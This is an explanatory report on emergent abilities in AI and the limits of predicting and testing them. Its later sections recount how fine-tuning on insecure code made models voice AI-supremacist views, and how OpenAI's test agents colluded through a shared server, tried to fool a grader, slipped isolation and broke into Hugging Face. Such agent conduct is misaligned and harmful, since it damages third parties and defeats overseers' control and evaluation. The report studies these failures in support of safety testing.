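Accuracy per token rises and the expected number of wrong tokens falls, both in equal steps. But the chance of a perfect answer stays near zero at first and then rises sharply, from 11 to 60 per cent in the last step. On a test of only a hundred questions, the weakest model would probably get none right and seem to lack the ability.

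Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, the jumps became smooth improvements. When they kept the strict score but used many more questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92 per cent of published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, came from two all-or-nothing metrics. They then produced apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a suitable metric.

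Schaeffer came close to denying step 3 in an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). He said that bigger models perform better, but that there was no evidence that they are more than the sum of their parts. His paper supports a narrower claim. He and his colleagues argue that if people call an ability emergent because it is unpredictable, and a different metric makes it predictable, then the emergence was an illusion. As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out, they do not tell anyone to stop using strict metrics.

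Strict metrics often measure what people care about. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a ten-step attack on a computer network may fail if one step fails. A model whose success rate on such an attack rises from 11 to 60 per cent has become much more dangerous, even if the underlying improvement was smooth. Given Schaeffer's result, a developer who tracks the success rate of each step might foresee this jump. But she would still have to know which task to track, and real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge.

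Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two large sets of exam questions began to improve only once a model's training loss fell below a certain level, even when the researchers used continuous metrics. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a network cannot solve unless it has enough layers for the task's difficulty, and changing the metric would not remove that limit.

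### Different results from the same training

A training run starts from random weights and takes its examples in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. Most studies of scaling train one model of each size, so they cannot show whether a difference between models comes from size or from the seed.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add long numbers, using 200 seeds for each size. They trained the networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on numbers of 40 digits. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, with networks that mostly succeeded in one and networks that mostly failed in the other. The share of successful networks rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one network of each size could still see a sudden jump in performance when one landed in the successful cluster. The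 clusters remained under a continuous metric, so strict scoring could not have caused them.

In another experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Every question in the training data fitted two rules. A network could move the auxiliary verb of the main clause, as English requires, or whichever auxiliary came first. For "The dog that can swim does bark", the first rule gives "Does the dog that can swim bark?" and the second gives "Can the dog that swim does bark?" On new sentences that separated the rules, most of the six-layer networks scored 100 per cent, while some scored 0. The networks had the same design and the same mix of training data but had learned different rules, much as the toy network could fit its one example in two ways.

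This variation makes it harder for a developer to learn about one model by testing another from the same recipe. But it may matter mainly near the size at which an ability becomes learnable. Zhao and colleagues also took two of Alibaba's Qwen models, reset their last layers at random with 80 different seeds, and trained them further on a mixture of news and exam questions. The versions with half a billion parameters split into two clusters, while those with 1.5 billion all learned to answer in the right format. Nobody has trained a leading model hundreds of times to see how much its abilities vary, because the cost would be enormous.

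### Jumps explained from a network's internals

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what changes inside a model when it suddenly gains an ability. They studied Pythia, a set of public language models with saved copies from many points in training and ten training runs, each with a different random seed, for each size. In one test, the model was given a sequence that ended in 9, then the start of the same sequence again, and had to predict the 9. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters did, but at different points in training.

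The attention heads in a language model of this kind determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Just before a model learned the task, the relevant heads drew on earlier tokens almost evenly. Just afterwards, some concentrated on the previous token and others on the token to copy.

Baherwani and colleagues then copied the new attention patterns into the model as it was before it had the ability, and this recovered most of the improvement. The result is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the suspected cause and got the expected effect. In an artificial task where they knew the right pattern, pushing the attention heads towards it made learning smooth and almost immediate. However, they mostly judged each ability by a single example, and all their language models were small by current standards.

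Krakauer and colleagues want this kind of explanation before anyone calls an ability emergent. They do not think a jump in a score is enough, because an ordinary computer program may also do nothing useful until someone adds the last line. The simpler description they require has to come from a reorganisation inside the network, for example if it has compressed what it learned or found basic elements it can reuse on new tasks.

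Some researchers are particularly cautious about claims of emergence in systems that learn. Water molecules are simple and alike, so the patterns they form come from their interactions. A language model takes in a huge amount of human knowledge during training, and each of its weights changes individually. An impressive ability may therefore come from the training text rather than from any new organisation of the model's parts.

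Researchers consider Othello-GPT one of their better candidates for emergence. The network was trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, yet it seemed to form an internal representation of the board, which it had never been shown. But one study described its internal model as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues found only weak evidence that the network used the representation to choose moves.

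Their standard is useful for deciding what "emergence" should mean, but it does not establish whether a model is safe to release. An ability that comes straight from the training text can be just as dangerous and unexpected as one that meets all their conditions.

### Forecasts of particular abilities

Researchers have also tried to forecast a network's test scores without examining its internal workings. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether scores improved predictably as the training loss fell. Scores did so on only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent. On the others, they jumped, got worse, rose and fell, varied too much, or showed no trend. Small changes in the set-up could also change the trend. Scores on one test of common sense followed an irregular trend in one group's experiments and a clean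 one in another's, although both groups used some of the same training data.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple had more success in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), where they predicted accuracy directly from the amount of computing, without first predicting the loss. Their formula was −log *Q* = *A*/*C*ᵅ, where *Q* is the accuracy (adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests), *C* is the amount of computing, and *A* and *α* are constants for each test. After fitting the constants to smaller models, they predicted the scores of models that used up to 6.7 times as much computing. Across twelve popular tests, their predictions were off by about two percentage points on average.

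The two results conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training data and the ratio of data to model size fixed. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), loss is a good guide to ability when the training data stay the same, even if the model's size or architecture changes. The Apple researchers also fitted their formula only to models that already scored at least five points better than chance. Their method can therefore predict how quickly an ability will improve once it has appeared, but not when a model that is still guessing will start to learn.

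In the talk *Complex Systems View of Large-Scale AI systems*, Rish (2023) described curves that bend smoothly from one power law to another and seem to fit nearly every published result, including sudden transitions. This more flexible formula does not solve the problem of prediction, because it is easier to fit a bend that has already happened than to predict the next one from data that stop before it.

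Experts' predictions have sometimes been wrong too. The mathematician Terence Tao expected FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to resist AI "for several years at least". Kolt and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 soon solved more than 25 per cent of the problems, whereas earlier models had solved 2 per cent.

Measurements inside a network may give earlier warning of a new ability than its loss does. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 tiny language models that differed only in their seeds and tried to predict when each would learn to copy a repeated sequence. He watched for attention heads that focus on the previous token, since a model needs these before it can copy. They typically appeared 975 training steps before the ability, or about 15 per cent of the run, while the loss gave only about 50 steps' warning. He then tested the forecasting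 rule on new models, having fixed it in advance. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language.

Howe also tried to make his method fail. He designed an artificial language in which those heads were useful for another reason, and trained ten models that could not learn to copy. His original rule gave a false alarm for all ten. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of copying in the model's output, gave none. The work is promising, but it comes from one independent researcher and covers only very small models and a single ability whose mechanism others had already found. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says researchers cannot yet tell whether new methods will make such abilities easier to forecast, and that they disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are.

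### Emergent misalignment

So far, the question has been whether researchers can predict abilities they already know how to test. Behaviour that nobody thought to look for is more worrying. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to do one narrow bad thing could make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment.

Researchers took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, and fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a smaller set of examples. In these 6,000 examples, users asked for help with code, and the assistant gave them code with security holes without mentioning the danger. None of the examples involved politics, violence or the future of AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. Its answers sometimes included dangerous advice or the claim that AI should enslave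 humans.

On a set of selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The fine-tuned model gave such answers less often on a broader set of questions, so a few ordinary conversations might not have revealed the problem. A later version of the work, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports rates of up to 50 per cent in some models.

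Betley and colleagues also ran controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts. The effect did not arise when they fine-tuned models on secure code, so further training on code was not enough to cause it. It also did not arise when they used insecure code but presented it as educational, for instance as a reply to a user who needs examples of security holes for a class. The insecure code alone therefore cannot explain the change, and what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions seems to matter.

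Researchers already knew that fine-tuning can make a model help with harmful requests it would once have refused. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats emergent misalignment as a related but separate failure, because a model may bring up harmful ideas in reply to harmless questions. The paper also reports that misaligned models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to make directly harmful recommendations. A single rate of bad answers would not show this difference.

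Before publishing, Betley and colleagues gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones among them, and asked how surprising each would be. These researchers rated the real results highly surprising. Rating surprise is not quite the same as forecasting, and a different group might have been less surprised. But the ratings are better evidence than the usual claim that a result was unexpected, because they were collected before the raters knew which results were real, and people often think afterwards that they knew all along.

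### An explanation that came afterwards

Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI found internal features that helped explain the effect. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a network's activity into patterns that people can more easily interpret. One pattern was most active on text from morally questionable characters, and it became more active when fine-tuning made a model misaligned. The researchers could make a normal model's answers misaligned by strengthening this pattern, and could improve a misaligned model's answers by weakening it.

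This suggests that a language model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of people, including dishonest and cruel ones, and that fine-tuning it on secretly insecure code can make it behave more like an untrustworthy character in general, because such a character is more likely to write that code. The OpenAI researchers also found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples could mostly undo the damage.

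This account may be incomplete, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. Their explanations make different predictions, but the evidence for each comes from different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet compare them fairly.

Even a complete explanation of emergent misalignment would not change the field's failure to foresee it. But if a simple account of a few internal patterns is enough to explain the behaviour, it was probably never irreducible, and someone with better tools might have predicted it. The failure would then support only the weakest reading of step 1, that nobody had managed the derivation yet, although that may be enough for a company deciding on a release.

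The case gives stronger support to steps 2 and 4. An inspector who read the training examples would have found insecure code, and one who tested the model's programming would have found that it wrote insecure code too. Neither would have discovered its statements about enslaving humans. Betley and colleagues found those by asking the whole model questions on other subjects. This test was quick and inexpensive, but someone had to think of it first.

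Researchers can now watch for the internal pattern in new models, perhaps before any harmful answer appears. The OpenAI researchers reported that the pattern could help predict whether a model would be misaligned. But this warning, like Howe's, is possible only for behaviour that somebody has already discovered and traced to a mechanism.

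## What happens when many AI agents interact

AI agents in a group can read, plan and respond to one another, whereas the units of a single network only do arithmetic. Step 3, the claim that capable AI systems are complex, therefore fits groups better than single networks. Researchers have studied groups of simple programs on Wikipedia and groups of language models in controlled experiments. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents formed a far larger group that nobody had planned, and most of its members later attacked another company's computers.

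### Wikipedia's editing bots

Wikipedia's volunteers write programs called bots to undo vandalism, check spelling, add links between language editions and do other routine work. In 2014 bots made about 15 per cent of all edits. *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016) examined edits in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 and found conflict even among bots designed to help the encyclopedia.

Such a conflict doesn't require intelligence. If one bot changes every X to Y and another changes every Y to X, they will undo each other's changes for as long as both keep running. As with Braess's paradox, testing either bot alone would not reveal the problem, but anyone who read both rules could predict the loop.

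According to a replication, *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018), some of these reverts were not conflicts. On 15 September 2009, DarknessBot made 25 reverts in a few minutes, including one that restored a page to exactly its state before an edit by another bot, Xqbot. Both bots maintained redirects, which are pages that send readers from one title to another. Two human editors disagreed about the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and the bots were updating redirects as a result. A count of reverts would class this as a conflict, although the bots were in effect working together. Anyone who measures a group's behaviour therefore also needs to know what its members were doing.

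### Conventions in populations of language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether language models would develop shared habits without being told to. They repeatedly paired 24 agents at random, and both agents in each pair picked a "name" from the same ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its own last five rounds, including its partners' choices. The instructions did not mention a group, so agents had a reason to match their current partner but none to seek wider agreement.

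The researchers ran separate populations on four models: three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In every case the whole population came to use one letter, and with all but the oldest model this happened within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. A simple mathematical model of the game matched the rise in successful pairings well, so forecasters could predict that rise while ignoring almost everything about how language models work.

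It was harder to predict which letter would win. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, populations settled on A, because individual agents strongly preferred it from the start. With only Q and M on offer, agents of all four models started out with no clear preference, but their populations still favoured one letter. Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened in Llama 3.1:

| An agent's choice | Chance of choosing M |
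|---|---|
| First | 50.8% |
| Second | 48.7% |
| Third | 56.3% |

After a match, an agent almost always kept its letter, and after a first mismatch it almost always switched. The asymmetry appeared after two mismatches. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed both times, went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. As M became slightly more common, agents that played it found more matches and kept playing it, so the small difference grew.

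Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can arise even when individuals have none, but the individuals lacked a bias only when their memories were empty. The figures for the third choice come from giving a single agent different histories, so a tester who thought of doing this could have found the bias without running a group. With two letters and five remembered rounds, a tester could try all 4⁵ = 1,024 full histories. With ten letters, there are 100⁵, or ten billion. Testing agents individually can therefore work in a very small case, but it soon becomes impractical unless the tester knows which histories will be common.

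The researchers also measured how hard it was to overturn a convention by taking populations that had settled on one letter and adding agents that always played the other. The share of these agents needed ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent (16 agents in a group of 24). Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weaker convention without any such agents. An earlier experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25 per cent, a poor guide to any of these cases. The comparison between models is imperfect because the populations that one agent could convert also had shorter memories. Still, an attacker who controls one agent may be able to change the habits of a whole group, and a developer who has tested one model can't assume that the next version will be equally resistant.

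Critics objected that the models might have learned about such games from their training data, in which case the results could not be distinguished from recall. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), from the group behind the original study, accepts that more work is needed. Recall could plausibly explain why the agents coordinate, but it explains less naturally why they treat Q and M differently after two failures. The distinction matters little for safety, since a harmful convention would do the same damage wherever the agents' habits came from.

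### Information that only a group carries

Suppose two people each toss a coin in secret, and a third wants to know whether the coins match. She learns nothing about this from one result, because the chance of a match is still 50 per cent, but she can work out the answer from both. Information theorists use "synergy" for information that is available only from sources in combination, and "redundancy" for information that each source provides on its own.

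Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used these ideas to test groups of ten agents. Each agent proposed a number, and the group tried to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the size of the group or see one another's numbers, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. The group can overshoot if every agent reacts the same way. For example, if the total is 20 too low and all ten agents add 5, the new total is 30 too high.

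*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment with groups of AI agents. Some groups received only basic instructions. In others, each agent also got its own persona, and in a third set the researcher both assigned personas and told agents to think about what the others might do. Groups with only basic instructions showed strong synergy over time, but their members' guesses were poorly aligned with the goal. Personas made the differences between members more stable. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups did better when they had both, with members pursuing the same goal in different ways.

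The paper argues that researchers should use measures like these before they call a group's behaviour emergent. That would be better than inferring emergence from a good score, since a group can carry information of its own and still perform badly. But synergy is relevant to step 2, not step 1. For example, whether two coins match is a perfectly synergistic fact, yet anyone who knows both results can work it out at once. When synergy is high, testers will miss something if they examine the members one at a time, but they still won't know how hard it would be to derive the group's behaviour from complete knowledge of all the members.

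### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can break into a given program through one specified weakness. Each agent was supposed to work alone. According to OpenAI's August technical report, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents stuck on their tasks had started leaving messages for one another on a server that supplied all of them with software. Three hours after the first message on the main board, on the evening of 8 July, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent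 more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce answers that would pass the test. They did not rely on these answers, because they had read the paper describing the test and expected an automated judge to check how they had got each one. They therefore spent days looking for ways to fool the judge, although METR understands that OpenAI was not running that check.

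The agents divided up the work. One of them took over the notes of an agent that was running out of time and became a coordinator. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Other agents passed its assignments on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents also developed rules for holding or vetoing an action, and set up mailboxes to keep the board usable. After one agent accidentally posted in another's name, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures. But the coordination often failed. For example, one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when none replied.

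On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and shared them. The next morning it found a way to read files on one of the company's servers. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 to over 90 per cent, and about 700 joined in all. They gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private data and code. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the following day. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

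The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to steal solutions, while METR concludes that the agents mostly wanted clues about how the test was scored. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, METR judged that about 60 were mainly interested in scoring and about 30 in solutions or other agents' records. METR examined the agents' reasoning more closely than OpenAI did, but it had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the reading. METR warns that this may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were. OpenAI could also redact parts of METR's report, although METR says the redactions were not important to its conclusions.

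### Emergence or repeated misconduct

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways a group of agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude, meaning they cooperate when they should not. These failures can happen even when no individual agent is faulty. For example, two pricing programs might each do what its owner wants and still collude against customers.

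OpenAI's agents colluded, but they were also faulty individually. On 8 May, before any message board existed, a single agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to get round the block on its internet access. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing systems outside their task. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face acknowledged in their reasoning that this was out of bounds. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." About 95 per cent of the agents ran on the same experimental model, so they had the same faults.

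One model misbehaving many times would explain the willingness to cheat, but not the scale. If each of 1,200 isolated agents had a one in a thousand chance of finding a way into Hugging Face, there would be a 70 per cent chance that at least one got in, but on average only 1.2 would. When agents share discoveries, one that gets in can pass the method to hundreds of others.

The group also did things that no agent could have done alone, however often it tried. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't learn from its own submission how the scoring works. Some agents used the message board to arrange for information about the scoring to reach the others after they themselves had stopped. Several agents risked their own tasks in this way to help the group. One of them had most of its time left and went ahead after another agent urged it to. METR judges that even very long-lived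 agents of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones on their own.

The group's behaviour was emergent in the usual sense, because it arose from interaction among the agents. It may well have been weakly emergent too, since nobody knows how to predict, without running the agents, which one would become a coordinator or when the group would turn to Hugging Face. But nobody has shown that such a prediction is impossible, and some of the behaviour is easier to explain than its scale implies. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and its report suggests that they generalised this habit to unapproved channels.

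Krakauer and colleagues would also require a shorter description that predicts what the group does. METR's account of coordinators, teams and shared rules is shorter than 70,000 messages, but METR wrote it afterwards and did not use it to predict anything. Researchers could use a measure like Riedl's to test how much the group's messages improve predictions of its next moves beyond those based on individual agents' records.

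This is the best evidence so far for step 3. The agents adapted to one another, their discoveries changed what others did, and the group's abilities exceeded those of its members. But it is only one incident, involving an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, with many safeguards switched off. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted mostly run one narrow agent at a time and have nothing comparable.

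### What tests of a single agent could have revealed

A test of one agent could have revealed that the agents were willing to cheat. After the incident, OpenAI created a test that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more room to reason, so a short test might have missed the problem.

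Testers could even have studied how one agent responds to a group by giving it a fake message board, much as Ashery and colleagues gave one agent different histories. If most copies of the model had joined a fictional attack, that would have been a strong warning. But the method has the same limitation as in the letter game. Someone would have had to think of a message board and fill it with realistic messages, and the most important real messages came from the group's own discoveries. A fake board also would not have shown what hundreds of agents could achieve with the real one.

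Runs with many agents revealed the behaviour in advance. In May, agents in training began leaving requests for one another on the shared server. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked the server out. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the significance of the messages at the time. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others.

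This supports step 4, the claim that studying a whole system can reveal a useful share of its behaviour, though observing the system is of little use if nobody is responsible for interpreting what it does. OpenAI had set out to measure how well individual agents could hack, and the evidence about the group was a by-product that few people were looking for.

### Isolation and limits on communication

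Someone who doubts step 3 could reply that developers do not have to let agents form a group. If a thousand agents cannot affect one another, they are separate systems, and developers can learn how all of them behave by testing one enough times. If the agents communicate only a little, the group might still be nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, with strong links inside each agent and weak ones between them.

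OpenAI intended to keep the agents separate but did not succeed. They had separate working environments but shared a server, where one agent could see traces of what others were doing. In early July OpenAI took the compromised server offline, replaced it and closed the routes that agents had used. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to pass messages through the replacement. Some also exchanged files through outside services.

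The incident shows that OpenAI had not isolated its agents, not that isolation does not work. A server that every agent can write to connects them, even if its owner provides it only for downloading software. OpenAI's responders later removed the server from the agents' environment. They could have done this earlier, though it would have made some tests harder to run. The company now plans to use several independent barriers, so that one mistake does not connect everything.

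The incident does reveal a difficulty missing from Simon's example of a building. Agents with an impossible task searched for any route that might help them, whereas heat does not look for gaps in a wall. Training made this worse. OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply over one of the training runs behind the main model. An engineer checking whether a group is decomposable must therefore use the agents that will actually run, and check again after further training.

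Isolation also prevents agents from sharing work, which is often why firms use several. A firm can instead restrict what they exchange, for example to an order number and a yes or no, but each restriction removes some of the benefit. Isolation would not have corrected the agents' individual conduct either, since the agent that tried to get round its internet block on 8 May had no other agent to collude with.

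## What testing before deployment can and cannot show

Step 4 of the argument, that controlled study of a whole system can reveal a useful share of its behaviour, is in tension with step 1. If nobody can derive a system's behaviour from its parts, it isn't obvious why its behaviour in a laboratory should indicate how it will behave elsewhere.

Testers can use sampling to estimate how often a system fails, even when they can't predict individual failures. A manufacturer with no theory of why bolts break can still pull a few hundred apart and estimate how many of the rest are weak. Her estimate assumes that the bolts she tested are like the ones she sells. AI testers likewise need failures to be about as common in use as in tests. They don't need one run to match another, because behaviour that nobody can foresee in a single case may still occur at a steady rate.

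A steady rate is most plausible when many people hold separate conversations with a model, because one conversation has little effect on the next. It is less plausible when agents influence one another. For example, about 1,200 agents shared a message board before the attack on Hugging Face, so they were closer to one trial of a group than to 1,200 trials of a single agent.

### Four methods and their assumptions

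Developers can study a system before release in several ways, and each requires something different to carry over into use:

| Method | What testers observe | What has to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The system with artificial users, tools or networks | It responds to the imitations as it would to the real things |
| Smaller or earlier versions | A related but less capable system | Faults change gradually from one version to the next |
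| Evaluation of the full model | The model itself on chosen tasks | The tasks include the kinds that cause trouble in use |
| Trial with limited users | The model with a few real people | Those people resemble later users, and the measurements pick up the trouble |

Simulation is quick and finds ordinary faults well. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank checks changes to its customer service agents. The agent talks to simulated customers, and tools that depend on stored records return invented responses in the correct format. A batch of 100 runs takes less than ten minutes. The checks caught failed tool calls and a configuration missing the software that reads the agent's tool requests. Nubank does not expect the simulation to reproduce real use perfectly, and it also relies on live results when deciding what to deploy.

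A simulation can also make a task too easy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for them to break into. AISI notes that its ranges have no active defenders and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms. Anthropic's Mythos Preview took over one range, which showed that it could attack small, weakly defended networks, but not how it would perform against good defences.

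Test results for one version of a model can be a poor guide to how the next will behave. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-5.5 never carried out an unrequested attack in AISI's simulations, though AISI gave it a smaller set of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2 per cent.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of much the same fault, and it showed the opposite trend. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards used in its products, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Someone predicting Astra's behaviour from Sol's results would therefore have been too optimistic on AISI's test and too pessimistic on OpenAI's.

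These results also show a limit of evaluating the full model. Both organisations tested GPT-6 Astra itself, and one found no violations while the other found them in more than a quarter of runs. Both figures may be correct, because the tasks differed. But neither shows how often Astra exceeds its authority in general, and there may be no single rate.

### Replaying old conversations

Developers often test safety with prompts chosen to provoke failures. Such prompts can reveal what a model is capable of doing wrong, but not how often ordinary users will see it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI uses to estimate this:

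1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
5. Count how often each known kind occurs, and use that rate as the forecast.
6. After release, count again in real conversations and compare.

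Researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models to test a method of forecasting misbehaviour before deployment. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes. Across the releases, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 84 per cent of cases where the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. On the kinds that OpenAI's difficult prompts also covered, it was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the prompts.

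The method did less well when compared with simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than this assumption, partly because many of the rates hardly changed. It was more accurate mainly for rates that changed considerably, predicting 8 of those 11 better.

Williams and colleagues made their worst error on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, they replayed conversations from the period when GPT-5.4 was in use, so that the users' messages were no longer out of date. Most of the largest errors remained, mainly because the test software did not behave like the real product. Without that mismatch,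 their worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

That is fairly encouraging, because engineers can improve test software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. The method can also find faults that nobody had listed. When the researchers later applied their search to a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, a behaviour that had first appeared in that model. This is one example of a fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence that the search would find a rare one. OpenAI has nevertheless adopted the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section of such forecasts for internal coding work.

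Outsiders can't normally see a company's conversations, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, still small enough to tell common faults from rare ones.

### Clean tests and rare failures

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures. If each test has the same chance *p* of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* tests come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on *p* is the value at which so lucky a result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

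(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so *np* ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If people then use the system ten million times a day, her result is compatible with 3,000 failures a day:

| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at ten million uses |
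|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 30 |
| 30,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 |

The last column is an upper limit, so the true number might be zero. But a developer who wants to rule out more than one failure a day by this method needs 30 million tests without a failure. If each test takes an agent an hour, that comes to about 3,400 years of running time. The developer could spread the work over many computers, but it would still cost too much for most purposes.

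Even these figures overstate what testing shows if the tests aren't independent. If the developer asks 100 questions 100 times each, she has run 10,000 tests but sampled only 100 questions. With no failures, she still can't rule out that 3 per cent of users' questions would cause trouble. The rule also assumes that her questions come from the same mix as users' questions and that she notices every failure.

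Williams and colleagues give a harder case, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of including it, but a system that handles ten million conversations a day would fail this way about once a day. They suggest testing risky conversations more often than they would come up by chance, then correcting the estimated failure rate to account for this. This makes each test more informative if testers have some idea which conversations are risky.

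### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test that finds no failures can still help researchers estimate how likely failures are. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it refuses today might succeed on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this randomness to forecast failures that have not yet happened. For each request, they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response will show the unwanted behaviour. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of requests increases.

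Suppose that the riskiest 1 in 100 requests have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least one in 10,000. In powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. Ten times as many requests has reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. Jones and colleagues assume that each further tenfold increase will reduce it by the same proportion:

| Riskiest request in | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
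|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

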